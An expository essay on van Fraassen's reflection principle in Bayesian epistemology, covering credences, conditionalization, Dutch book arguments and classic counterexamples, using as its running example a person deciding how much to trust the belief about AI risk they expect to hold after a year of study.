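# The Reflection Principle and Beliefs One Expects to Hold After Conversion

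## Degrees of belief and the reflection principle

In 1984, the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, a rule about how a person's present beliefs should fit with the beliefs they expect to hold later. Roughly, people should treat their later selves as experts. For example, someone who is sure that by this evening they will be 70 percent confident of rain should be 70 percent confident of it now. Philosophers have argued about the rule ever since, largely because people can sometimes foresee a change of mind that they have no reason to trust.

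Suppose someone has heard the main argument for AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Their confidence that the argument is sound is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They are considering studying it for a year, and expect that they may be at 0.40 afterward. Should they raise their confidence now, since they may well hold the higher figure once they are better read? Or does the forecast give them reason to distrust the study?

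A year of study is an ordinary way to learn things, but students also spend it with particular people and a particular reading list, and they can come out with new habits of judging evidence as well as new evidence. Conversion, in the broad sense relevant here, is a large, lasting change of belief in which a person's way of weighing evidence may also change. The reflection principle is the most exact form of the argument for moving toward an expected future belief now, and the argument for distrusting that belief rests on the principle's exceptions.

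### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, represents everything a person believes at one time as a credence function, which assigns a credence to every claim. For credences to be consistent, none can be negative, a claim that has to be true must get 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. So a credence of 0.05 that the argument for AI risk is sound implies a credence of 0.95 that it is not.

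A conditional credence is a credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. The symbol Cr(A | E) stands for the credence in A given E. To find it, one takes the credence that A and E are both true and divides it by the credence in E:

Cr(A | E) = Cr(A & E) / Cr(E)

Suppose a traveler wonders whether the evening train will be late and whether it is snowing further up the line. The first column below gives the traveler's credences before any news arrives.

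| Possibility | Now | On learning of snow | On learning there is no snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, train late | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Snow, train on time | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| No snow, train late | 0.10 | 0 | 0.125 |
| No snow, train on time | 0.70 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Train late, in all | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The traveler's credence in snow is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, so the credence in a late train given snow is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. Conditionalization is the rule that on learning E, and nothing beyond E, one's new credence in A should equal one's old credence in A given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into steps. The traveler who learns of snow first sets the credences in the two snowless possibilities to zero, then multiplies the other two by a common factor, here 5, so that they add up to 1. Within the snowy possibilities, a late train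 remains three times as likely as a punctual one, because news of snow does not by itself favor either over the other.

Conditionalization specifies how people should update their credences, but not which credences they should start with. Two people with different starting credences can conditionalize correctly on what they learn from the same year of reading and still finish far apart.

### The principle of 1984

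Van Fraassen stated his rule in an article called *Belief and the Will*. In Briggs's notation it is:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r

Cr0 is the person's credence function now, Cr1 is their credence function at some later time, and A is any claim. The expression to the right of the bar, Cr1(A) = r, is the claim that the person's later credence in A will be r. This claim can be true or false, and the person can have credences about it. The letter r stands for a definite number, such as 0.40, and not for a description like "whatever I end up thinking". In words, on the supposition that I will later have credence r in A, my credence in A now should be r.

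The person considering a year's study satisfies this instance of the rule if, supposing that their later credence is 0.40, they now regard the argument as 40 percent likely to be sound. This doesn't require predicting that the year will end at 0.40. It amounts to thinking that such a result is a good deal more likely if the argument is sound than if it isn't. Someone who thinks the year would end at 0.40 whether or not the argument is sound has already broken the rule.

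The traveler example shows why the principle can look almost trivial. The traveler's credence in a late train will be 0.75 if and only if they learn of snow. Supposing that the later credence will be 0.75 is therefore the same as supposing that there is snow, and the credence in a late train given snow is 0.75. The same reasoning applies to the other column. It relies on two unstated assumptions, that the traveler is certain they will conditionalize on the news and certain the news will be true. Briggs proves that these two certainties guarantee the principle, given some idealizing assumptions about self-knowledge and the possible evidence.

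The traveler must be certain that they will conditionalize; it is not enough that they will in fact do so. Van Fraassen argued in 1995 that anyone who changes their mind only by conditionalizing obeys a version of the principle. Briggs credits Jonathan Weisberg with finding the mistake in this argument, which confuses the opinions a person might really arrive at with the opinions the person thinks they might arrive at. A traveler who will respond perfectly to the news may still suspect that they will panic and believe the worst, and so have doubts about their later credence.

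Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, applies the principle only where the person gives positive probability to having the later credence r, since the conditional credence would otherwise require dividing by zero. Rescorla adds that most philosophers still find the principle implausible, because a person can sometimes foresee that their later credence will be a bad guide.

Van Fraassen began from William James, the American philosopher and psychologist who had argued in *The Will to Believe* that people may sometimes adopt a belief that the evidence does not settle. Van Fraassen wanted to allow for such beliefs. If they are allowed, conditionalizing on evidence cannot be the only reasonable way to change one's mind, but some constraint should remain. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) later described reflection as a weaker condition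 than conditionalization and a partial answer to what should replace it. People who obey it can still leap beyond their evidence, but they cannot both foresee that they will, on balance, leap in a particular direction and leave their present beliefs unchanged.

Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, lists earlier near-equivalents of the rule, published by Spohn in 1978 and by the statistician Michael Goldstein in 1983, and finds the idea close to explicit in Bruno de Finetti's work of the 1930s. Robert Binkley gave an all-or-nothing version in 1968: if you now believe that you will believe something tomorrow, you should already believe it. Spohn also cites Haim Gaifman's account of what it means to treat a source as an expert, which is that, given the source's credence in a claim, you would adopt that credence as your own. The reflection principle then requires you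 to treat your later self as an expert. This suits some later selves better than others, and Spohn confines the principle to changes that the person regards as favorable, such as learning.

### Present credence as an average

A second equation follows from the first, and most applications use it. Suppose a person is sure that they will have some exact credence in A at the later time, though they do not know which. The possible values of r then divide up everything that might happen. By the ordinary rules of probability, the present credence in A is the sum, over all these values, of the chance of ending at r times the credence in A supposing that one ends at r:

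Cr0(A) = Σ Cr0(Cr1(A) = r) × Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r)

So far this is arithmetic that binds anyone with consistent credences, whatever they think of their later self. The reflection principle now allows one to replace the last term with r:

Cr0(A) = Σ r × Cr0(Cr1(A) = r)

The right-hand side is the expected future credence, the average of the credences one might later have, each weighted by how likely one now thinks it is. Under the reflection principle, present credence equals this average. The traveler has a 0.20 chance of ending with a credence of 0.75 and a 0.80 chance of ending with 0.125, so their expected future credence is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.25, the same as their present credence.

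Many philosophers now state the principle in this averaged form. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) does so and describes a simple way to violate it. A person has credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. If it lands heads, they will learn this and raise their credence to 1. If it lands tails, they will fail to register it and stay at 0.5. Their expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is higher than their current 0.5. But they have no evidence favoring heads. The gap comes entirely from the foreseen failure to register tails, so it would be sensible for them to keep their credence at 0.5. A student who took in every point in favor of a view and missed the points against it would be in a similar position.

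### The range principle of 1995

Few people have credences as exact as the traveler's. Someone may think rain at least twice as likely as not, and no more than three times as likely, without having any more definite opinion. Their credence is between 2/3 and 3/4, with no single figure to average. Van Fraassen's later version, the General Reflection Principle, allows for this by requiring that a person's current opinion about an event lie within the range of opinions that, as far as they can now tell, they may hold about it at a given later time.

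Van Fraassen motivates the reflection principle with the case of a weather forecaster, which he had come to prefer to the betting argument he used in 1984. At six in the evening, the forecaster announces a 50 percent chance of rain tomorrow. New data will arrive overnight, and the forecaster's own manual specifies how to revise the forecast in light of them. A listener works through the manual and discovers that every possible pattern of overnight data leads to a morning forecast below 20 percent. Without knowing whether it will rain, the listener can tell that the evening forecast is not the best available estimate, because it is too high by the forecaster's own procedures.

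For a single claim, this is a much weaker demand than matching an average. The traveler's possible later credences run from 0.125 to 0.75, and any present credence between them would pass. The person with credence 0.05 in the argument for AI risk would pass too, unless they were sure that the year's study would leave them with a higher one. The range principle also doesn't require much trust in one's later self. Van Fraassen points out that a person may think they are prone to overconfidence, or that chance will strongly affect what evidence they encounter, and these thoughts only widen the range.

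The principle is less weak than it seems, though. Van Fraassen means it to cover every estimate a person makes, including estimates of quantities, which lets him derive the 1984 rule from it. To do so, let X be the claim that one's later credence in A is exactly x. Define a quantity q that equals 0 if X is false. If X is true, q equals 1 − x when A is true and −x when A is false.

Now ask what the person will estimate q to be at the later time. If their credence in A is then something other than x, they will know that q is 0. If it is x, their estimate is x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x, which is also 0. Every estimate they might come to have is therefore 0, and the range has shrunk to a point. By the range principle their estimate today must be 0 too:

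(1 − x) × Cr0(A & X) − x × Cr0(not-A & X) = 0

Collecting terms gives Cr0(A & X) = x × Cr0(X), and dividing by Cr0(X) gives Cr0(A | X) = x, which is the 1984 principle. The argument assumes that the person has exact credences and will know, at the later time, what they are. A person who meets these conditions and follows the range principle must also follow the averaging rule. The range principle is less restrictive for people with vaguer opinions, which most of us have on most subjects.

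### Predictable direction, unpredictable average

The averaging rule allows reasonable people to predict which way their next change of mind will go. It can seem to rule this out, on the grounds that anyone who could predict the change would already have made it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99 percent confident that a certain candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. They should be 99 percent confident that their credence is about to go up.

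The credence has a 0.99 chance of rising by 0.01, to 1, and a 0.01 chance of falling by 0.99, to 0, if the paper reports a defeat. These possible changes offset each other exactly. The expected future credence is therefore 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, the same as the current credence, so there is nothing to adjust in advance. Raising the credence to 1 before reading the paper would ignore the possibility of a defeat.

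In the newspaper case, the person will probably move toward what they already think is true. Carlsmith thinks this is what usually happens, and that people should mostly expect new evidence to support their current beliefs. He takes an exception from Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk. You are in a boat, and you think it 80 percent likely that there is a waterfall two miles downstream. If there isn't one, there will be a sign to that effect a mile from here. If there is, you think there is a 10 percent chance that it is large enough to kill you. Your present credence in dying is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. If you pass the one-mile mark without seeing a sign, your credence in dying will rise to 0.10. So you can predict, with 80 percent confidence, that you will become more worried about something that you think probably won't happen, both before and after. The other 20 percent of the time, you will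 see the sign and stop worrying, so your expected future credence is 0.08, as it should be.

Online rationalists, a community with a keen interest in probability and AI, know the averaging rule as conservation of expected evidence. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post on one of their forums, describes the familiar complaint that people whose credence in AI risk creeps upward over a long period without ever falling should notice the trend and jump to the end of it. But in the boat, credence would also rise in many small steps if there were many marks along the bank where a sign might have appeared and none did. The trend counts against those people only if they had no good reason to think, at each step, that their credence might fall sharply. An outsider cannot tell from the record of what did happen whether they had such a reason.

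### How far a trusted credence can grow

While the averaging rule leaves the direction of change open, it does limit the size of the change one can expect. Suppose a person's present credence in some claim is c, and let p be the chance, by their own lights, that their later credence will be at least x times as large. The outcomes in which it grows that much contribute at least p × xc to the expected future credence. All the other outcomes contribute something that cannot be negative, because credences never go below zero. The total is therefore at least p × xc. By the averaging rule the total is c. Hence p × xc ≤ c, and dividing both sides by xc gives

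p ≤ 1/x

A credence that one trusts has at most a one-in-two chance of doubling and at most a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. The chance reaches its limit only if the credence falls to zero whenever it does not grow. The traveler's credence in a late train may triple, from 0.25 to 0.75, and the chance of this can be at most one in three. The actual chance is one in five, because the train might be late even without snow.

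The bound covers growth at a fixed later date, but Carlsmith states it for a credence *ever* reaching the higher level. This stronger form also holds if one trusts one's credence at every stage, because the later time can be the first moment the credence reaches that level, or the end of the period if it never does.

The reflection principle sets no matching limit on how likely a credence is to shrink. A person at 0.20 might have an 80 percent chance of dropping to 0.10 and a 20 percent chance of rising to 0.60. The expected credence is still 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.20, so the principle allows this even though halving is far more likely than not. People who are nearly certain of a claim do face a limit, because a fall in their credence is a rise in their credence that the claim is false. Someone at 0.9999 has a credence of 0.0001 that it is false. Falling to 0.99 would multiply that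 by a hundred, so they should give such a fall no more than a 1 percent chance.

The bound applies only if the present credence is above zero and carefully considered. Carlsmith imagines pressing someone for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They blurt out one in 10^50, then revise it to one in 10^40 a few seconds later. Their figure has grown by a factor of ten billion, but this doesn't mean that a one-in-ten-billion event has occurred, because the first number never summarized a real view about what they might think later.

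The most important condition is that the person trusts their later credence. The derivation used the averaging rule, which came from the reflection principle, and someone who expects their later credence to be distorted has no reason to accept either. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a fear of flying, who knows that once on board they will think a crash far more likely than they do now. They can be almost sure that their credence will grow tenfold and still be right not to change it today. So a person whose forecast exceeds the bound, as Carlsmith suspects of many who put AI risk very low, can restore consistency in more than one way. They might raise their present credence, or decide that the large change is less likely than they had supposed. They might also keep both figures and conclude that the later credence will not deserve their trust, but then they need to explain what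 will go wrong with it.

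## The arguments for the principle

Van Fraassen's original case for the reflection principle was a betting argument. Such arguments assume that a person's credences are the prices they consider fair for bets. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain, for example, considers 0.70 a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair at the person's own prices but together guarantee a loss. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the example of Alan, who has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and credence 0.5 that not all of them are. Alan will pay 0.60 for a ticket on the first claim and 0.50 for a ticket on the second. He pays 1.10 in total and exactly one ticket will pay 1, so he loses 0.10 whether or not all whales are mammals.

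Alan's credences conflict at a single moment. In the 1970s, philosophers began to apply the same reasoning to changes of belief, with some bets made now and others later. A planned series of such bets is called a Dutch strategy.

### Van Fraassen's three bets

Van Fraassen's 1984 article considers someone who may become fully convinced of a certain hypothesis. They give a credence of 0.4 to becoming convinced of it, and 0.2 to becoming convinced of it wrongly. So if they suppose that they will become convinced, they think it only 50 percent likely that the hypothesis is true. The reflection principle requires them to think it certain. A bookmaker who knows their credences sells them three tickets:

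| Ticket | What it pays | When it pays | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conviction | 1 | They become convinced and the hypothesis is false | 0.2 |
| Conviction | 0.5 | They become convinced | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| No conviction | 0.5 | They do not become convinced | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |

The tickets cost 0.7 in total. If the person does not become convinced, only the no-conviction ticket pays, and they get back 0.5. If they do become convinced, the conviction ticket pays 0.5. They are now certain that the hypothesis is true, so they think the wrong-conviction ticket is worthless and will sell it back for a token sum. Either way they lose about 0.2, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the hypothesis.

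Briggs gives the general recipe. Let d be a person's present credence that they will later have credence r in A, and let n be their present credence in A on the supposition that they will. The reflection principle requires n to equal r. If n is lower, the bookmaker buys a ticket on A from them today at price n, with the sale cancelled if they do not reach r. If they do reach r, they will be willing to buy the ticket back at price r, and so lose r − n. A side bet on whether they will reach r spreads this loss over both outcomes, so that they lose d × (r − n) whether or not they reach it. If n is higher than r, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet. Van Fraassen's example has d = 0.4, r = 1 and n = 0.5, which gives the loss of 0.2.

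The person considering a year's study of AI risk could lose money in the same way. Suppose they see an even chance that they will end the year at 0.40, but would give the argument only 0.05 even on that supposition. They sell the bookmaker a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if the argument is sound, with the price refunded unless they end at 0.40. They also stake $17.50 on a side bet that returns $35 if they end there. If they do, they buy the ticket back for $40, and their balance is 5 + 35 − 40 − 17.50 = −$17.50. If they end anywhere else, they lose the $17.50 stake. (All this assumes that someone will eventually be able to settle whether the argument is sound.)

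### The derivation from conditionalization

A second argument needs no bets. Suppose a person is certain that they will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive findings, E1 to En, and certain that they will conditionalize on it. By the law of total probability,

Cr0(A) = Σ Cr0(Ei) × Cr0(A | Ei)

Each Cr0(A | Ei) is a credence the person might end up with, so their present credence is an average of the possible later ones. The 1984 rule follows from considering only the findings that would take their credence in A to r. Let G be the claim that one of these findings turns up. For each such finding, Cr0(A & Ei) = r × Cr0(Ei). Adding these equations gives Cr0(A & G) = r × Cr0(G), and hence Cr0(A | G) = r. The person is certain that their credence in A will end at r if and only if G is true, so this is the reflection principle.

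Van Fraassen found it remarkable that philosophers had attacked reflection without raising the same complaints against conditionalization, which most of them accepted and which seemed to imply reflection. But Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither rule entails the other. A person can conditionalize without having been certain that they would, like the traveler who fears they will panic. A person can also satisfy the reflection principle this morning, when they are certain they will conditionalize, then panic at the news this afternoon and fail to conditionalize.

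Deriving Reflection from conditionalization requires several further assumptions. The person must know their own present conditional credences and be certain that they will conditionalize, and the findings they might learn must exclude one another and cover every case. Weisberg's version also requires certainty that they will know their own later credences. Briggs replaces this last requirement with a weaker one, that the person is certain their evidence will be true and that conditionalizing is the right way to respond to it. Weisberg considers the assumptions about self-knowledge poor and concludes that conditionalization and Reflection express largely independent ideals.

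*Superconditioning* (2024) considers shifts from one set of present credences to several possible later sets. These shifts can all be represented as conditionalizing within a single larger space of possibilities if and only if the present credences are a weighted average of all the later sets. So changes of mind that obey this averaging rule can always be described as if they came from learning something, but this doesn't establish that they did. Someone who worries that a year of study will alter how they weigh evidence is questioning the assumption that they will conditionalize, and the derivation gives them no reason to accept it.

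### Earlier and later selves

The betting argument is the more ambitious of the two because it doesn't assume that the person will conditionalize. David Christensen, who also devised a well-known counterexample involving a drug, objected in 1991 that a conflict between beliefs held at different times need not be a mistake. Someone who believes a claim on Monday and denies it on Tuesday may just have changed their mind, which is different from believing the claim and its denial at once. Christensen thinks a person's beliefs at different times don't need to agree any more than two people's beliefs do. If one neighbor has credence 0.3 in rain and another has 0.7, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from the first for 0.30 and sell it to the second for 0.70. Together the neighbors lose 0.40, but neither has necessarily reasoned badly.

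Mahtani describes a sensible person who could lose money in much the same way. Their credence that today's cricket will be canceled is 1/2 in the morning and rises to 3/4 by lunchtime, as storm clouds gather. A bookmaker who knew in advance that it would rise could buy a ticket from them for £0.50 and sell it back for £0.75. To rule out cases like this, Mahtani allows the bookmaker to know a person's credences only once the person has them. Van Fraassen's bookmaker meets this restriction, because the plan relies only on the credences the bettor has when making each bet. But the restriction doesn't rule out the case of the neighbors, who may know each other's credences and still have no duty to agree.

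Briggs replies to Christensen that people need some agreement with their later selves to reason and plan, and that the earlier and later selves of anyone who manages their beliefs well will fit together better than two strangers. The requirement should let people change their minds and only stop them from adopting policies for doing so that they now regard as senseless. But I can reasonably hold you to a policy you have adopted without faulting you for predicting that something will one day cloud your judgment.

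Bets made at a single time can cause similar trouble. In Mahtani's example, Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but she is only 80 percent sure that this is her credence. She will therefore sell for £0.80 a ticket that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75. Since it is, she is bound to lose £0.20, and a bookmaker who could see her credences would know it. But it is hardly irrational to be slightly unsure of one's exact credence. So the trouble with van Fraassen's argument may have less to do with time than with betting on one's own beliefs.

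### Refusing the first bet

A bettor who foresees the loss could decline to start betting. Isaac Levi suggested something like this in 1987, and Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) developed it into an objection by treating the bets as a sequence of linked decisions. The student of AI risk can foresee that they may want to pay $40 next year for a ticket they would sell for $5 today. If they keep the ticket and decline the side bet, the bookmaker wins nothing.

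Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, replied by treating the person whose beliefs are in question as a bookmaker. The bookmaker publicly posts fair prices, and everyone knows the rule for revising them. The argument is then about whether the prices are coherent, so it doesn't matter that a prudent person might avoid trading at them. Skyrms found no formal mistake in the classical arguments and thought that he, Levi and Maher now agreed on most of the substance.

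Van Fraassen's later example of a boy named Pierino makes a similar point without probabilities. Pierino values one block as much as three marbles, and knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. Today he will give three marbles for one block. In a year he will give nine blocks to get the marbles back, a net loss of eight blocks. If he says he will refuse the second trade, he is withdrawing his forecast of what he will value. Refusing today's trade is harder to criticize, since nobody has to accept an offer that is merely fair. Pierino would then avoid losing blocks, but his present and expected valuations would still conflict. The bets alone cannot settle whether that conflict makes him irrational.

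### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs argues that a person can be open to a Dutch strategy without being incoherent. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't has beliefs that cannot all be true. But someone who believes only that they hold those two beliefs could be right about themselves, and may even have good evidence for it. Briggs calls this second case self-doubt.

To tell the two apart, Briggs takes the bets a person actually makes and asks how those same bets would have turned out in other possible situations, including ones where the person's beliefs are different. Bets that lose in every situation, such as Alan's tickets on whales, reveal incoherence. Suppose that van Fraassen's bettor does not become convinced. They have paid a total of 0.7 for three tickets and have sold nothing back. Had they become convinced, and had the hypothesis been false, those three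 tickets would have been worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, a profit of 0.8. The tickets therefore guarantee a loss only in combination with what the bettor will believe.

There is a very similar betting argument for conditionalization, and Briggs thinks it does reveal incoherence. Its last bet depends on what the person has learned, whereas van Fraassen's depends on what they have come to think. Briggs assumes that people cannot be mistaken about their evidence, and so considers only situations in which that evidence is true. In all of them, the bets together lose money. On this account, someone who violates the reflection principle suspects that they will fail to conditionalize, which can be reasonable. Briggs keeps the principle only for people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence, a restriction called Qualified Reflection.

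Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that the test counts too many people as incoherent. Suppose van Fraassen's bettor will know, at the later time, whether they have become convinced. This knowledge is then part of their evidence, and the test covers only situations consistent with it. That excludes the situation with the profit of 0.8, so the bettor now counts as incoherent, even though the only change is that they know themselves better.

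Briggs accepted this result in correspondence, arguing that a coherent person must be certain of conditionalizing and cannot just happen to do it. Mahtani finds this too strict. In Mahtani's example, a spectator at a chess game hears from a master that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator quickly works out the right player but isn't quite certain of having reasoned correctly. It would be odd to call the spectator incoherent. Mahtani concludes that, without a better test, the betting arguments for conditionalization and for reflection either both succeed or both fail.

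Mahtani's 2015 paper proposes a replacement test, modeled on logical consistency, in which a set of bets reveals incoherence only if it loses money under every reinterpretation of the nonlogical words. Alan's tickets would still lose money if "whales" meant pencils. The bets against someone who violates reflection depend on what "credence" means, so reinterpreting that word can remove the loss. The paper leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization passes the test. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, agrees that the argument for reflection fails but rejects this reason. He argues that people bet on definite claims, and that what a bet would have paid if its words had meant something else doesn't affect whether it guarantees a loss.

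### What the bookmaker has to know

Rescorla's own objection is that the bookmaker has to find out whether the bettor has become convinced, in order to know when to buy back the wrong-conviction ticket. People often misread one another's opinions. If the bettor becomes wrongly convinced and the bookmaker fails to notice, the bettor keeps the ticket and finishes 0.8 ahead. A bookmaker who rarely makes this mistake will still nearly always win. But the argument needs the bettor's loss to be guaranteed, because even the most rational bettor can lose a fair bet.

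The bookmaker would not need to know this if the bettor were sure to know it. A person who knows that they have not become convinced will also regard the wrong-conviction ticket as worthless, so the bookmaker can offer a token sum for it in every case. The bettor will then have paid 0.2 for a ticket they are certain to sell for almost nothing. Rescorla denies that people know themselves this reliably. Defense attorneys may be highly confident that a client is guilty yet convinced that they think otherwise. By contrast, a person who plans to update by some rule other than conditionalization faces a sure loss even if everyone involved is fallible in these ways. Rescorla does not decide whether this is enough to vindicate conditionalization.

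The objection doesn't defeat a weaker form of reflection. In *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, Pettigrew (2020) considers the requirement that your present credences be *some* weighted average of the credences you might later have. The weights don't have to match how likely you think each outcome is, but the same weights must work for every claim. Suppose you have credence 0.3 in one claim and 0.6 in another, and you will later have either credence 1 in both or credence 0 in both. Each present credence lies between the possible later ones, but you violate the requirement because the first claim needs a weight of 0.3 on the outcome where you have credence 1, and the second needs a weight of 0.6.

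Pettigrew proves that anyone who violates the requirement can be led into a sure loss by later bets that all their possible later selves would accept, so the bookmaker doesn't need to know which later self the person has become. For example, the weather forecaster described earlier this evening gives a 50 percent chance of rain and is bound to give less than 20 percent in the morning. Tonight the forecaster will pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and tomorrow will sell it for 0.25, losing 0.20 whether or not it rains. Pettigrew also proves the converse, that nobody who meets the requirement is open to a sure loss of this kind.

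Another of Pettigrew's proofs uses accuracy instead of money. Suppose the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.50 tonight and is certain to give it 0.20 in the morning. Each forecast's penalty is the square of its distance from the truth, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. If it rains, the two penalties add up to 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. If it stays dry, they add up to 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Forecasting 0.35 both times would have given a lower total in either case, 0.845 if it rains and 0.245 if it stays dry. Pettigrew shows that such an improvement is possible for anyone who violates the requirement, and for nobody else.

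These results constrain the person considering a year's study little more than the range principle did. That person can keep a credence of 0.05 in the argument as long as the year might also lower it. Even when two credences conflict, the proofs do not show which one is at fault. In the forecasting example, the improvement came from changing both.

### The forecaster without the bets

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the principle on betting. The betting arguments assume a theory of decision that may be too simple, and he saw no reason to make an account of opinion depend on solving the problems of decision theory. He thought bets could still make a problem vivid, but that the forecaster should be troubled even if no one offered any, because the evening forecast is a poor guide for anyone who has to decide tonight whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow.

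Van Fraassen also describes how the fault would show in a track record. A cruder forecaster, for example, might announce "rain" when the chance is above two-thirds and "some chance of rain" when it is between one-third and two-thirds. Take 100 days on which the forecaster's procedures lead from "rain" in the evening to "some chance of rain" the next morning. If it rains on more than two-thirds of those days, the morning announcements were too cautious; otherwise, the evening ones were too bold. The two sets of announcements can't both be good, whatever the weather, and the forecaster can work this out from the manual in advance.

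Van Fraassen takes such a conflict as a sign that the person cannot regard themselves as following a rational policy for changing their opinions. He compares it to saying "It will rain tomorrow, and I do not believe that it will rain tomorrow", which might well be true but which nobody could coherently believe. In his view, people who stand behind their opinions are committed to revising them only in ways they can endorse, and this gives them a modest reason to trust what they will think later.

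The forecaster is well placed to keep such a commitment because they wrote the manual and can correct it. Someone about to spend a year among particular teachers and books has no manual to inspect, and may expect some of the changes in their thinking to come from company, repetition or fatigue, whatever they resolve beforehand. Van Fraassen accepts that integrity covers only what is in a person's power.

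## Drugs, memory loss and corrupting influences

The best-known counterexample to the reflection principle involves an imaginary drug, LSQ, which Christensen described in 1991. Anyone who takes LSQ comes to believe, with a credence of 0.99, that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you are certain that you will take it before this evening. Then you are certain that your credence in being able to fly will be 0.99, so the reflection principle requires you to have that credence now. But learning about the drug and its effects gives you no evidence that you can fly.

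As Briggs points out, the problem arises even if you only think that such a lapse might happen. Someone may see only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being given LSQ, but no other way that they could end up 0.99 confident that they can fly. On the supposition that they do end up that confident, they still think that they can't fly, so they violate the principle.

Briggs considers two ways LSQ might work. It might raise people's credence further than their evidence supports, in which case they fail to conditionalize. Or it might make them believe something false that would be good evidence that they can fly, such as that God has descended from the clouds and told them so. They would then be responding correctly to false evidence. Either way, anyone who expects to take LSQ lacks one of the two certainties that Briggs's proof of the principle requires.

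### Drink, drugs and persuasion

Maher gives a more familiar case. You are sure that you could not drive safely after ten drinks, but you are also sure that after ten drinks you would be certain you could. If you know that you will have ten drinks tonight, the principle requires you to be certain now that you will be able to drive home safely. Saying that a rational person would not drink so much is not an adequate defense of the principle, because the drinking might not be voluntary.

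A defender of the principle could say that the drunk person will not really be you. Maher calls this a desperate move. It works only if you are certain that ten drinks would end your existence, and Maher knows nobody who gives that idea any credence.

Some defenders might accept the principle's advice, however odd, but Maher draws out a further consequence for them. A bookmaker lets you bet on a fair coin, calling either heads or tails. You win $1 if you are right and lose $2 if you are wrong, so you would lose an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet, and you decline. Now you can take a free and harmless drug that will make you certain how the coin will land. You think it equally likely to make you certain of heads or of tails. If you obey the reflection principle, you now think that whichever outcome you become certain of will be the right one. You therefore expect to win $1 by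 taking the drug and betting, so you ought to take it, even though you would in fact be calling the coin at random.

Van Fraassen replied that people who expect a way of changing their minds to make their opinions less reliable are committed to not using it. He thought Maher's argument resembled the idea that people who want to maximize their expected gains should become more confident of the outcomes they prefer. The reply explains why a sensible person would refuse the drug. But refusing it for that reason means doubting the credence it would produce, which the principle does not allow.

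Whether the principle holds depends on whether the new belief would be a good guide to the truth, not on whether a drug caused it. If a benevolent genie were going to make the coin land however the drug led you to expect, the drug would be a good guide and the principle would hold. A persuasive magician who had no idea how the coin would land could leave you with a certainty as worthless as the drug's would be without the genie. Maher suggests that regarding a change of credence as learning is the same as satisfying the principle with respect to that change. On this view, a year of reading does not count as learning merely because it consists of arguments.

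### Lost and doubtful memories

William Talbott's example, also from 1991, involves forgetting. You are eating spaghetti for dinner and expect to forget the meal. Later you will remember only that you eat spaghetti about 10 percent of the time, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.10. Under the reflection principle, your credence should be 0.10 now, even though you can see the spaghetti on your plate. The later credence will be sensible for someone who has forgotten the meal, and it won't depend on false evidence, but it will rest on less evidence than you have now.

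Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, explains why people should not generally make their current beliefs fit their later ones. People rarely store their evidence separately from the conclusions they drew from it. Christensen believes that India has more people than the United States, for example, but can't remember whether this came from school, a newspaper or a parent. Discarding the belief would mean discarding whatever learning produced it. A later self therefore has a reason to preserve an earlier self's beliefs, but this gives the earlier self no reason to adopt the later one's. Spohn (2023) adds a separate, backward-looking principle to deal with forgetting and other unfavorable changes.

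Frank Arntzenius devised a stranger case in 2003. Monks are taking you to the city of Shangri-La, and they toss a fair coin to choose the route. If it lands heads, you travel through the mountains. If it lands tails, you travel by sea, and the monks will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. You are now on the mountain path, so you are certain that you are traveling through the mountains. When you arrive, you will remember them, but you would have the same memories if you had come by sea, so your credence that you came through the mountains will drop to 1/2. By the reflection principle, your credence should already be 1/2 while you can still see the mountains.

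In this case you lose no memories, and the monks never tamper with your mind. Your confidence falls only because they would have done so if the coin had landed the other way. Conditionalizing could not produce this fall. If your credence in A is 1, then for any E, your credence that A and E are both true equals your credence in E. Your credence in A given E is therefore Cr(E) / Cr(E) = 1, so you stay certain of A.

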